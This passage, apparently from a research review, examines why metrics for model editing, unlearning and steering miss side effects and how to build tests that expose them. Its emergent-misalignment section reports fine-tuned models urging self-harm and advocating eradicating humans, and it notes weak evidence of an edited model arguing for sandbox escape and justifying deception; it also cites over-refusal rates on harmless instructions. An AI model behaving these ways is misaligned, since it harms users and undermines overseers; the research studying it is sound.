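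Limited compute explains some of the missing measurements better than others. Measuring KL divergence on the same prompts requires one extra run of the original model, and a researcher can store the results. Generating free text and having a judge score it takes more compute, as does running a broad set of benchmarks. For SteerScope, Yang and colleagues ran the less compute-intensive benchmarks on all 500 concepts, the more intensive ones on 50, and tested full fine-tuning on only 20.

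Shared software also makes the old scores the easy choice, because a team that starts from existing code gets them without having to write anything. *CounterMoral* took its "traditional locality metric" from EasyEdit, a widely used library for editing models, and *HiEdit* ran competing methods with code from two earlier papers.

There is less evidence about reviewing habits, but the printed formulas suggest that few people check these definitions closely. *MoEEdit* and Zhang and colleagues both print the neighbour test reversed, so that a model that used the new answer for every neighbour would get full marks. The HiEdit paper prints the probability of the question instead of the probability of the original answer. These are probably errors in the text, not the code. HiEdit's unedited Llama-3 scores 89.8, which makes sense only if the test ran in the right direction.

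### Objections

Benchmark authors often stated the limits that later critics found. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact partly because ZsRE's score was insensitive to damage, and Thaker and colleagues say they don't aim to discredit any one unlearning benchmark, since a comprehensive one is extremely hard to build. Much of the fault therefore lies with later users who used a score without its warnings. A warning may also have little effect on the paper that contains it. Wang and colleagues explain that the CounterFact scores can be inaccurate when the new answer is long, because the calculation cuts both answers to the same length. They still put those scores in their main table and the stricter ones in a second table.

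A narrow score can also be good enough to rank methods, even if its values mean little. The contrast score did put Liu and colleagues' five edited versions of Llama-3 in the right order. The HiEdit study shows where this breaks down. The stricter score in this table is the percentage of neighbour prompts on which the model's top choice is the correct answer:

| Llama-3-8B on CounterFact | Contrast score | Stricter score |
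|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.8 | 21.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| ROME | 48.5 | 1.2 |
| HiEdit | 45.7 | 10.8 |
| RLEdit | 44.8 | 10.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.0 | 0.0 |

The contrast score shows that all five methods did serious damage. But it ranks AlphaEdit and ROME, which lost nearly all of the original model's correct answers, above HiEdit and RLEdit, which kept about half. All five contrast scores are close to the 50 that guessing would give, so the score isn't useful for ranking methods once the damage is severe. Teacher forcing has a similar weakness. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues found that it raised the scores of the worst methods most, which makes them look closer to the best.

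The most serious objection is hindsight. The cases in the first table were chosen because someone found a failure that a standard score had missed. They show how such failures happen but not how often, because nobody has counted the interventions whose scores gave a fair picture. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their test after inspecting failures by hand. Hindsight also makes the blind spots look more avoidable than they were. A developer could run countless extra tests, and calling the missing one incidental does not mean anyone could have picked it out in advance.

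Bajaj reports that 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents in deployed AI systems were silent, meaning that monitoring did not flag them. This figure is weak evidence about targeted interventions. Failures must be discovered before they can enter such a list, and one of Bajaj's six classes, failures of the evaluation itself, counts as blind by definition.

Sometimes researchers look for a hidden failure and find little. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and matching harmless ones. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. The rank correlation between violations on harmful instructions and refusals of harmless ones was only −0.10, so safer models had little tendency to refuse more harmless instructions.

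But the same correlation was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. Within each of these families, the models that committed fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions, and pooling all 72 models hid this. Seven models is a small sample, and models in one family differ in more than their safety training. Still, for a developer adjusting a single model, the correlation within its family is a better guide than the correlation across all 72 models.

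## Predicting a failure before choosing the metric

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by inspecting models that already had them. A designer can sometimes predict a failure earlier from how the method works, because the formula behind the intended change may also show where else the method will act. These predictions are better when researchers understand the method well. For a rank-one edit, the prediction follows almost directly from the algebra, while for fine-tuning it is much weaker.

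### The procedure

1. Write down what the method optimises, and on which data.
2. List changes to the model that would leave the proposed score where it is.
3. Pick out the changes that the method can make cheaply, either because they don't worsen its objective or because they come with the intended change.
4. For each one, name the symptom a user would see and the inputs that would show it.
5. Fix the prompts, the reference model, the measure and the pass mark before running the test.

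The second step alone gives an endless list. The rate of correct refusals would stay the same if a model forgot the capital of Peru, began refusing harmless requests that mention killing, or wrote all its refusals in verse. The third step shortens the list, because refusing in verse would raise the loss on every training example, whereas refusing anything that mentions killing would not raise a loss that includes no harmless requests. The fifth step stops a tester from choosing prompts after seeing which ones the model fails.

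### A rank-one edit

ROME changes a weight matrix W so that the edited subject's key, k\*, returns a new value, v\*. It does this while disturbing the outputs for a sample of Wikipedia keys as little as possible. If the proposed score were CounterFact's contrast score, it would stay the same if the edit disturbed only prompts that mention the edited subject, because the neighbour prompts rarely mention that subject.

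To see whether that change is cheap, take any other key k and subtract the layer's old output from its new one:

Ŵk − Wk = s(k) · (v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

The edit therefore adds the same vector to the layer's output for every input, scaled by s(k), which measures how much the input's key overlaps with the edited key. s(k) is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap.

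Suppose keys have only two numbers, k\* is (2, 1) and C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1). The denominator is 0.5 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 2. If the edited subject has the key (2.1, 0.9) in a different sentence, the overlap is 1.95/2, or about 0.98. A neighbour with the key (2, −0.8) has an overlap of 0.2/2, or 0.1.

The formula does not depend on what the prompt asks. The key at the end of "the Louvre" depends only on the text up to that point, so it should be similar whether the rest of the prompt is about the museum's location, its architect or Barack Obama's birthplace. In each case the layer adds nearly the full change towards "Rome", which attention can then carry to later tokens. ROME's objective barely penalises this change where it is unwanted, because any one subject is rare in the Wikipedia sample.

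The expected failure is that the edited model gives the new answer, or words related to it, when a prompt mentions the edited subject but asks about something else. To test for this, an evaluator can put a neutral sentence about the subject before an unrelated question and compare the edited model with the unedited one on the same text. The sentence should leave out the new answer because models tend to repeat recent words.

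CounterFact+ comes close to this test. The table uses the results from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues to show how many points each edited model scored below the unedited one:

| Model | ROME, CounterFact | ROME, CounterFact+ | Fine-tuning, CounterFact | Fine-tuning, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 3 | 35 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2 | 38 | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 30 | 4 | 9 |

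ROME's shortfall grew by at least 26 points on every model, while constrained fine-tuning's grew by at most 7. CounterFact+ puts the new answer in the prompt, so models may have done worse partly because they copied it. But accuracy also fell sharply on questions that named only the subject, like the ones about the Eiffel Tower's colour.

The formula describes the output of one layer. Later layers may amplify or cancel the push, so the formula can show where to look for errors but not how many answers will be wrong. ROME's update rule was public in 2022, a year before CounterFact+, so a designer could have made this prediction. However, it is easier to identify the relevant part of the algebra once the failure is known.

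### Why targeted prompts beat larger samples

If an intervention damages a share p of all prompts, a random sample of n prompts misses the damage completely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a change damages a model's answers to one prompt in 1,000, a test of 300 random prompts has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing the damage. A tester needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one damaged answer. Because one odd answer is easy to dismiss as noise, the tester may want to see at least five, which takes about 9,150 prompts for the same 95% chance.

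Now suppose the damage is this rare because only one prompt in 500 mentions the edited subject, and half of those go wrong. A tester who writes only prompts that mention the subject needs five of them:

| Share of test prompts that are damaged | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |

The prediction can be useful without being precise. If only one in 20 of the prompts it points to is damaged, testing 59 of them is about as likely to reveal the failure as testing 3,000 random prompts. A good guess about where to look can multiply the expected number of damaged prompts found by hundreds, whereas doubling a random sample only doubles it.

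A test built on a wrong guess about the failure will miss it however many prompts it uses, so a random sample of ordinary prompts is still worth having as a backup. The random sample also estimates how often users will meet the failure, whereas a 50% failure rate on prompts chosen to cause trouble is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

### Forecasting the side effects of steering

The basic steering methods have no training objective. The developer adds a vector, which affects the rest of the model in ways that no simple formula describes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* therefore measures which behaviours change together, then examines whether these links could have been predicted.

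The study covers 67 behaviours, from coding habits to empathy and refusal, in three models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers built a vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair expressed the behaviour and the other suppressed it. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their intended behaviour.

They applied each vector to 96 prompts at five strengths, with four replies at each strength. A judge model then rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings as the strength increased. The slope measures how much steering one behaviour changes the other. The slopes form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

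After correction for multiple comparisons, 33% to 50% of pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths tested, whereas random vectors in a small control moved ratings by about 0.007. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

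How terse or elaborate the replies are accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix, so any test of a new vector should check whether replies have become more or less elaborate. That check would not be enough on its own, because about half of the individual side effects remain largely unchanged when the researchers remove this pattern.

Developers often try to anticipate side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This can't work in general, because cosine similarity is symmetric, while steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. Among pairs in which each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

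Ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in effects held out from the fit, and the best variant explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so a developer can't take low similarity as evidence that a vector is safe.

The study's own forecast uses two components, both learned from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies without steering. One is a probe, rⱼ, a vector that recognises behaviour j from the activations in a later layer. The other is a matrix, T, that estimates what a change in the steered layer will look like when it reaches that later layer. For a steering vector vᵢ, the forecast effect on behaviour j is

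(Tvᵢ)ᵀrⱼ

If Tvᵢ is (0.5, 1) and the probe for brevity is (−1, 0.2), their dot product is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the forecast is less brief replies. Swapping the two behaviours changes both the vector and the probe, so the reverse forecast can have the opposite sign.

The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured effects they had held back, using only target behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Among the tenth of effects that the forecast ranked largest, it predicted the correct sign 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

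The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is less certain. For new steering vectors, the forecast's ranking of side effects had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine. But cosine predicted the correct sign for 66%, 75% and 67% of the effects it ranked largest, and these figures were not statistically distinguishable from the forecast's. The forecast has a clearer advantage in also covering behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

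It predicts the size of effects poorly. Of the five behaviours it ranked as most affected by a vector, only 25% to 34% were among the largest tenth of actual effects. Choosing the five behaviours that other vectors had moved most on average raised this to between 42% and 54%. That average requires steering measurements from the same model, so someone without them can't use it.

A developer who has already steered a model several times could therefore list the behaviours that change most easily, test those for every new vector, and use the forecast mainly to predict the direction of change. Neither the list nor the forecast replaces the test. The ratings behind the matrix come from one judge model, and when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, only four met the study's standard for agreement.

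### A precedent from gene editing

A standard test of gene editing missed some deletions because they removed DNA that the test needed. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts DNA at a chosen site, and the cell's repair usually leaves a small insertion or deletion. To check the result, laboratories copied a short stretch around the cut by PCR (polymerase chain reaction) and sequenced the copies. PCR needs two primers, short pieces of DNA that attach on either side of the site. If a deletion removes an attachment point, PCR can't copy that chromosome, so the sequencer reads only copies of the other one.

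*CRISPR/Cas9 targeting events cause complex deletions and insertions at 17 sites* (2017) describes this problem in mice. An animal with a large deletion on one chromosome and normal DNA on the other would look entirely normal.

In *Comprehensive analysis and accurate quantification of unintended large gene modifications*, Park, Cao and colleagues (2022) showed that short-range sequencing can miss large deletions. They edited human blood-precursor cells and grew 100 colonies, each from a single cell. Short-range sequencing indicated that 46 colonies had the same small edit on both chromosomes, but further tests showed that only four did. The other 42 carried a large deletion.

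They replaced the single test with a combination of tests. Long-range PCR copied a stretch of about 5,200 DNA letters, long enough to include many of the deletions that the single test had missed. Droplet digital PCR counted copies of the edited gene against a reference gene elsewhere, so a missing copy was evidence of a deletion. To measure the deletions' sizes, they used long-read sequencing and tagged each original molecule to correct for uneven copying. They checked the sequencing method on DNA with artificial deletions in known proportions.

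The short test could also make a treatment look better than it was. If 40 of 100 chromosomes have the desired repair and the test misses 20 of the others, the measured success rate is 40 in 80, or 50%. Aussel, Cathomen and Fuster-García (2025), in *The hidden risks of CRISPR/Cas*, warn that undetected deletions inflate repair rates in this way.

In one experiment from *Genome editing with the HDR-enhancing DNA-PKcs inhibitor AZD7648* (Cullot et al., 2024), for example, a drug meant to encourage precise repair raised deletions of a thousand DNA letters or more from 7.5% to 14.7%. It also increased precise repair from 7% to about 50%, as measured by long-read sequencing, but the short-read figures probably exaggerated the gain.

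The second step of the procedure would have exposed this blind spot, because a list of what PCR cannot copy has to include deletions that remove a primer's attachment point. Researchers still needed experiments to find out how often such deletions happen.

### Emergent misalignment

Testing the procedure on a failure outside editing, unlearning, refusal training and steering is fairer. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention replies that told users to electrocute themselves or advocated eradicating humans.

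The first two steps work well here. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the code in the training examples, and a natural score is how well the model handles similar coding requests. Both could stay the same while the model's answers about everything else changed. The procedure therefore leads to a test on conversations without code. A copy fine-tuned on secure code serves as a reference, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

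Even a small test of that kind could have found the failure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compares two sets of questions from the original study. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. At 6%, a tester needs 49 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned reply. The gap between the two rates also shows why the fifth step matters.

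The procedure is weakest at the third step. A model could fit the data by learning to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or by becoming an assistant that harms users in general. A designer cannot tell from the loss which is easier to learn, and fine-tuning has no counterpart to the overlap formula. In 2024, a designer might have expected the model to give careless technical advice, but probably not to call for eradicating humanity.

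Soligo and colleagues later found that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, a result cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues found something that resembles key overlap. A model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards. But the researchers fitted this relationship to scores from models that had already gone wrong, so nobody could have used it to predict the first case.

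The procedure would also not have shown which models were at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, however, only two showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. The effect appeared late in training, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the task. A designer who ran the right test on a small model, or stopped training early, could have found nothing and dropped the idea.

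Predicting the symptom is still hard. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, across eight models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall misalignment rates often differed in which behaviours had changed. A test for one expected symptom could therefore miss a model that had become misaligned in another way.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well AI systems can make such predictions from the training data. Their test has more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given failure, as measured by the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Leading models did poorly when asked directly. On cases split evenly between yes and no, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.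 Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chen and colleagues raised this to 80% by splitting the prediction into steps. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how consistently it pushes towards the predicted failure and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often that failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how prone the target model already is to it.

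The probabilities are only moderately informative. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for predicting the overall rate of about 22% in every case. The combined forecast also relies almost entirely on the rating for broad misbehaviour, which Chen and colleagues included because earlier studies of emergent misalignment had shown that it mattered. The forecast can help a developer decide what to test before training on a new dataset, but it could not have predicted emergent misalignment before those studies found it.

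## Building tests that try to break a metric

Testers can use a prediction about a method to decide where to look in a changed model. They can also test the score itself before relying on it, by looking for a model that has the failure and still scores well. One such model is enough to show that the score can miss that failure. This kind of search is called adversarial metric construction, and it is still uncommon. Li and colleagues, who found that unlearning scores miss reworded answers, call the failure cases of those scores "largely underexplored".

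### Finding a model that fools the score

Let f be the model before a change, g a candidate for the changed model, M a score that is higher for better models, and H the amount of harm. The tester tries to

maximise H(g), subject to M(f) − M(g) ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance, the largest fall in the score that people would still accept.

Suppose a shop edits its chatbot to say that customers have 60 days to return goods instead of 30. Its locality score is the percentage of 200 unrelated questions that the chatbot answers as it did before, and the shop accepts a fall of up to 2 points. The harm is the percentage of questions about other time limits, such as warranties, to which the chatbot now wrongly answers "60 days". A tester makes the edit in three ways:

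| Copy | Locality score | Wrong answers about other time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 0% |
| A | 99.5 | 4% |
| B | 98.5 | 70% |
| C | 91 | 95% |

Copy C does the most harm, but its score falls by 9 points, so the shop would reject it. Copy B passes because few of the 200 questions are about time limits, so a failure that affects 70% of such questions does not lower the score enough for the shop to reject it. A longer search might find something worse, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that the score is safe.

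The tester has to limit which models count as breaking the metric. Without a limit, every finite test fails, because a program could memorise the 200 questions, answer everything else with nonsense and keep a perfect score. The candidates should be models that a real method could produce at plausible settings, or systems that someone might release. The name filter that Thaker and colleagues built for TOFU qualifies, because a company could well release a filter and describe it as unlearning.

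A tester can also vary the data instead of the model. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes an auditor who checks unlearning metrics for an authority such as a regulator. The auditor looks for fluent text that is related to the forget set and on which the metric gives inconsistent results. One sign of a related text is that fine-tuning the model on the forget set makes the text much more likely. If such text exists, the metric is not an accurate or complete test of unlearning. Because the auditor is judging the metric and not a company's product, they can pick any model and forget set and read the weights from before and after unlearning.

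### Models whose true condition is known

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 unlearning metrics on models they already knew had or lacked the target knowledge, an approach they call meta-evaluation. They trained 60 copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. Thirty copies learned about the 20 authors chosen for forgetting, and the other thirty did not.

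Within each group they varied things that should not affect a good metric, such as the learning rate and the length of training. Some models in the first group learned the facts from the original questions and answers, some from paraphrases and some from biographies. In the second group, some models were trained on wrong answers to the same questions and others on biographies of celebrities, so that format alone would not distinguish the groups.

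A metric's faithfulness is its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the share of the 900 possible pairs, each with one model from each group, in which the model with the knowledge gets the higher score. A tie counts as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Robustness comes from two stress tests on a pool of about 400 models that had gone through unlearning. One rounds the weights to 4 bits. The other trains the model on the forget set for one pass. If a higher score means more surviving knowledge, the two measures are

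Q = min( score before rounding / score after rounding, 1 )

R = min( rise in a model that never had the knowledge / rise in the unlearned model, 1 )

Rounding adds no knowledge, so if it doubles a score from 0.2 to 0.4, the metric presumably missed something the first time, and Q is 0.5. If retraining raises the unlearned model's score by 0.6 and the other model's by only 0.3, R is also 0.5, because the unlearned model is learning the material faster than a model new to it would. The overall result is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, where robustness is itself the harmonic mean of Q and R.

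| Metric | Faithfulness | Rounding (Q) | Relearning (R) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction Strength, which ranked first, measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it needs the first three tokens of ten, the score is 0.7. Truth Ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one. ROUGE put about a fifth of pairs in the wrong order, since a model's answer can share many words with the reference answer even if the model hasn't learned the fact.

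Membership inference uses a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. It separated the two groups almost as well as any metric, but its results often changed when the model's weights were rounded. That is a fault if the metric should detect everything the weights still hold. Someone who only wants to know what the unrounded model reveals might consider the results before and after rounding both correct.

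The overall score can also be too high for a useless metric, such as one that gives every model 0.3. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean partly to penalise such a metric, which they describe as robust but entirely unfaithful. But every pair of models ties, so the metric's faithfulness is 0.5, not 0. If its robustness counts as 1, its overall score is 0.67, slightly better than the loss-based membership test. Measuring faithfulness as 2 · AUC − 1 would fix this, because guessing would then score 0.

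A more serious gap is that none of the 60 models had gone through unlearning, which tends to suppress knowledge in a model's answers without removing it. In the tested models that had the knowledge, nothing suppressed it. A metric could therefore separate these models perfectly from those without the knowledge and still miss knowledge that is present but suppressed. The stress tests partly make up for this, but a harder test would add models deliberately trained to suppress the knowledge.

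The two groups also contain no models that have forgotten too much, which matters when people use the approved metrics to rank unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by combining their four best memorisation metrics with a measure of general usefulness. Gradient ascent with retain training came first, with a score of 0.87. When they added a measure of privacy, which penalises a model for differing from one retrained without the data, the same method came last, with 0.009. Its forgetting score was 0.97, far above the retrained model's 0.31.

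The robustness figures are hard to compare because filtering meant that each metric was tested on a different set of models. Dorna and colleagues left out models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness, and also those that the metric under test did not classify as unlearned. This filtering is sensible, since a developer would only stress-test a model that seemed to have forgotten. But a metric that rarely classifies models as unlearned is then tested only on the most thoroughly changed ones. Without the usefulness filter, robustness to rounding was lower.

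All the results come from one small model and one artificial dataset. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the findings need testing elsewhere, and that a good metric may need more than faithfulness and robustness.

### Different models, different winners

Two studies from 2026 repeated the exercise, and their rankings disagree. Lee and colleagues compared 20 metrics, including their own depth score, using 150 unlearned models for the stress tests. They also changed the formulas, because the original ones penalise a score only for rising. Rounding can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the old formula rewards that as stability. Their version penalises changes in both directions:

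Q = 1 − |after − before| / (|after| + |before|)

R = 1 − |rise in unlearned − rise in reference| / (|rise in unlearned| + |rise in reference|)

A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives a Q of 1 under the old formula and 0.67 under the new one.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, tested 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text. These are the overall scores of three metrics that all the studies included, with each one's rank:

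| Metric | Text, 2025 (12 metrics) | Text, 2026 (20 metrics) | Images and text, 2026 (13 metrics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.73 (3rd) | 0.54 (16th) | 0.90 (3rd) |
| ROUGE | 0.70 (8th) | 0.46 (17th) | 0.92 (2nd) |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.66 (11th) | 0.77 (11th) | 0.82 (7th) |

ROUGE's score for relearning was 0.48 in the first study, 0.20 in the second and 0.96 in the third, so any claim that ROUGE is reliable or unreliable needs to specify the model and data. Extraction Strength did better, scoring 0.88 in the second study and ranking third behind two metrics based on the model's internal activations, but the third study did not include it.

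The new formulas explain only part of the difference between the two text studies. The loss-based membership test had a Q of 0.48 in the first study and 0.94 in the second. If 0.48 is an average over models, switching formulas on the same models could raise it to at most 0.65, so the rest of the increase must come from the choice of models or other settings.

Lee and colleagues ranked their own metric, the depth score, first, at 0.95. That does not make the result wrong, and the basic test came from Dorna and colleagues. But Lee and colleagues chose the new formulas, and their metric uses information that 12 of its 19 competitors lack, because it compares each model with one that was not trained on the forget set. The extra information alone does not explain the lead, since four other metrics use the same kind of reference model to assess a model's outputs and none scored above 0.79. An independent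 test on other data would be more convincing.

Chen and colleagues also ranked ten unlearning methods, and their table includes the original model, which had forgotten nothing, and a model that never saw the data to be forgotten. On a composite forgetting score, where higher is better, the original model scored 0.687 and the other scored 0.696. With a difference that small, the composite can hardly measure forgetting, even though some of its metrics separate such models well on their own.

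The same table shows how a broken model can look robust. Gradient ascent had the best robustness of the ten methods, 0.881, but its usefulness was 0.066, compared with 0.421 for the original model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model resisted attempts to recover the knowledge partly because it could no longer answer much. Their overall score is a plain average, so a high score in one area can offset a collapse in another. The original model scored 0.622 overall, higher than three of the ten methods.

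### Planting damage in measured amounts

Comparing models with and without a failure shows whether the score differs between them, but not how severe the failure must be before the score changes. A tester can find that threshold by planting the failure in increasing amounts.

The simplest way is to mix the outputs of two models. For a chosen share d of prompts, the tester uses a model that has the failure, and for the rest a healthy one. If the failure lowers an average score by D points when it affects every prompt, it lowers the score by about d · D when it affects a share d. The tester can detect it once this fall exceeds w, the amount by which healthy models differ anyway. The smallest detectable share is therefore

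d = w / D

If healthy copies' scores differ by 1 point and damaging every prompt lowers the score by 40 points, the score can detect damage to 2.5% of prompts. If damaging every prompt lowers the score by only 2 points, half the prompts have to fail before anyone can notice. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they varied MEMIT's preservation strength.

Mixing outputs lets a tester set the exact amount of damage, but the damage is artificial. A tester can instead fine-tune copies of the model on data with a growing share of bad examples, or add noise to the weights, as Anand did. This damage is more natural, but the tester has to measure its size separately. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) takes a related approach with image classifiers. It amplifies whatever is left of an unwanted association by an adjustable amount to see whether the old errors return.

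The check of the depth score on models that had never seen part of the forget set was a graded test of this kind. Lee and colleagues repeated it on larger models, with results similar to those at one billion weights:

| Share never seen | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An auditor could therefore read a score of 0.5 as roughly half forgotten, at least for knowledge the models never learned. These models, like the 60 in the first study, had not gone through unlearning, so the table does not show that the score is equally proportional for knowledge that unlearning has partly hidden.

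A graded test also needs a control that does comparable damage of a different kind. If a score meant to detect lost medical knowledge falls just as far when the model loses geographic knowledge instead, it is detecting damage in general. Such a score can still be useful for showing that something is wrong, but it does not identify the failure.

### Searching for differences nobody predicted

Planting a failure requires someone to think of it first. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that compares a model's replies before and after an intervention and describes in words how they differ.

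It first groups prompts by topic and has both models reply to the same ones. The prompts come from Persona, a set of statements expressing 135 traits and opinions, from the TruthfulQA test, and from BOLD, a collection of opening words from Wikipedia sentences. Next, GPT-5 reads 20 replies from each model on one topic and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next, then reads the hypothesis and a series of new replies, without being told which model wrote each one, and rates how well each fits the description of the original model. If the hypothesis is useful, the ratings will separate the two models' replies. Finally, GPT-5 groups the confirmed hypotheses into themes.

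With 135 hypotheses, some would pass an ordinary significance test by luck. The program therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts, here to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

pᵢ ≤ (i / 135) · 0.05

then accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. A lone finding would need a p-value below 0.0004, but if 41 hypotheses pass, the 41st needs only 0.015. About two of those 41 might then be false.

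Pope and colleagues first planted differences to see whether the program would find them. They told one copy of a small Gemini model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power, and compared it with an ordinary copy. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, and looked for each persona in hypotheses from the 35 topics that were not about it.

At least one hypothesis described the right persona in every run. That is an easy standard, because a judge that wrongly marked 10% of hypotheses as matches would report at least one match in about 97% of runs. The share of topics that revealed the persona is a better measure, and it averaged 65%. It ranged from 88% for a persona that wished to influence the world to 10% for one that opposed LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely played even when told to. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, the judge agreed with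 one human rater 83% of the time and with the other 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

They then applied the program to three real interventions. One was reasoning distillation, which trained Llama-3.1-8B on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The others were ten ROME edits to Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-2-7B made to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of confirmed hypotheses over three runs:

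| Intervention | Persona (135 tested) | BOLD (50 tested) | TruthfulQA (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Unlearning had the fewest findings even though the judge rated 400 replies per hypothesis, compared with 200 for the edits and 120 for distillation. More ratings make small differences easier to confirm, so a weaker test doesn't explain the low count.

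The distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on the subject, as expected from its training. It also described itself more often as an AI without goals of its own, and rejected harmful ideas that the original sometimes endorsed. These last two changes were side effects, though probably good ones.

The edits to the model went well by the usual measures, with success rising from 35.8% to 98.3%. Scores on a standard personality test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", shifted by an average of only 0.015. Yet in free writing the model kept bringing up politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. It described American entertainers as exiles, political prisoners and victims of assassination. This theme probably came from two of the ten edits, which set people's last homes to Tirana, the Albanian capital, and Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. The model also turned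 many prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, perhaps because the edits used a question format.

Pope and colleagues also report an ethical drift, including more willingness to justify deception, but the evidence for it is weaker. The hypothesis about entertainers had an AUC of 0.88. The hypothesis that the edited model argued more often for escaping a sandbox, a restricted environment for testing AI, had an AUC of 0.58, and 0.49 on other topics, which is no better than guessing. Confirmation also applies to a hypothesis as a whole, so if one mentions both Albania and deception, Albania alone may be enough to separate the replies.

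The result shows that a broad search can find a large change that neither edit success nor a personality test detected. All three runs used the same ten edits, so they cannot establish how often ROME causes this kind of drift.

The unlearned model left blanks, asked the user for missing words and gave vaguer or less accurate facts. None of the confirmed hypotheses from BOLD mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild (AUC of at most 0.64) and appeared almost only on BOLD, whose prompts ask the model to complete sentences about real people and things. Someone who searched with only the Persona statements would have reported no side effects.

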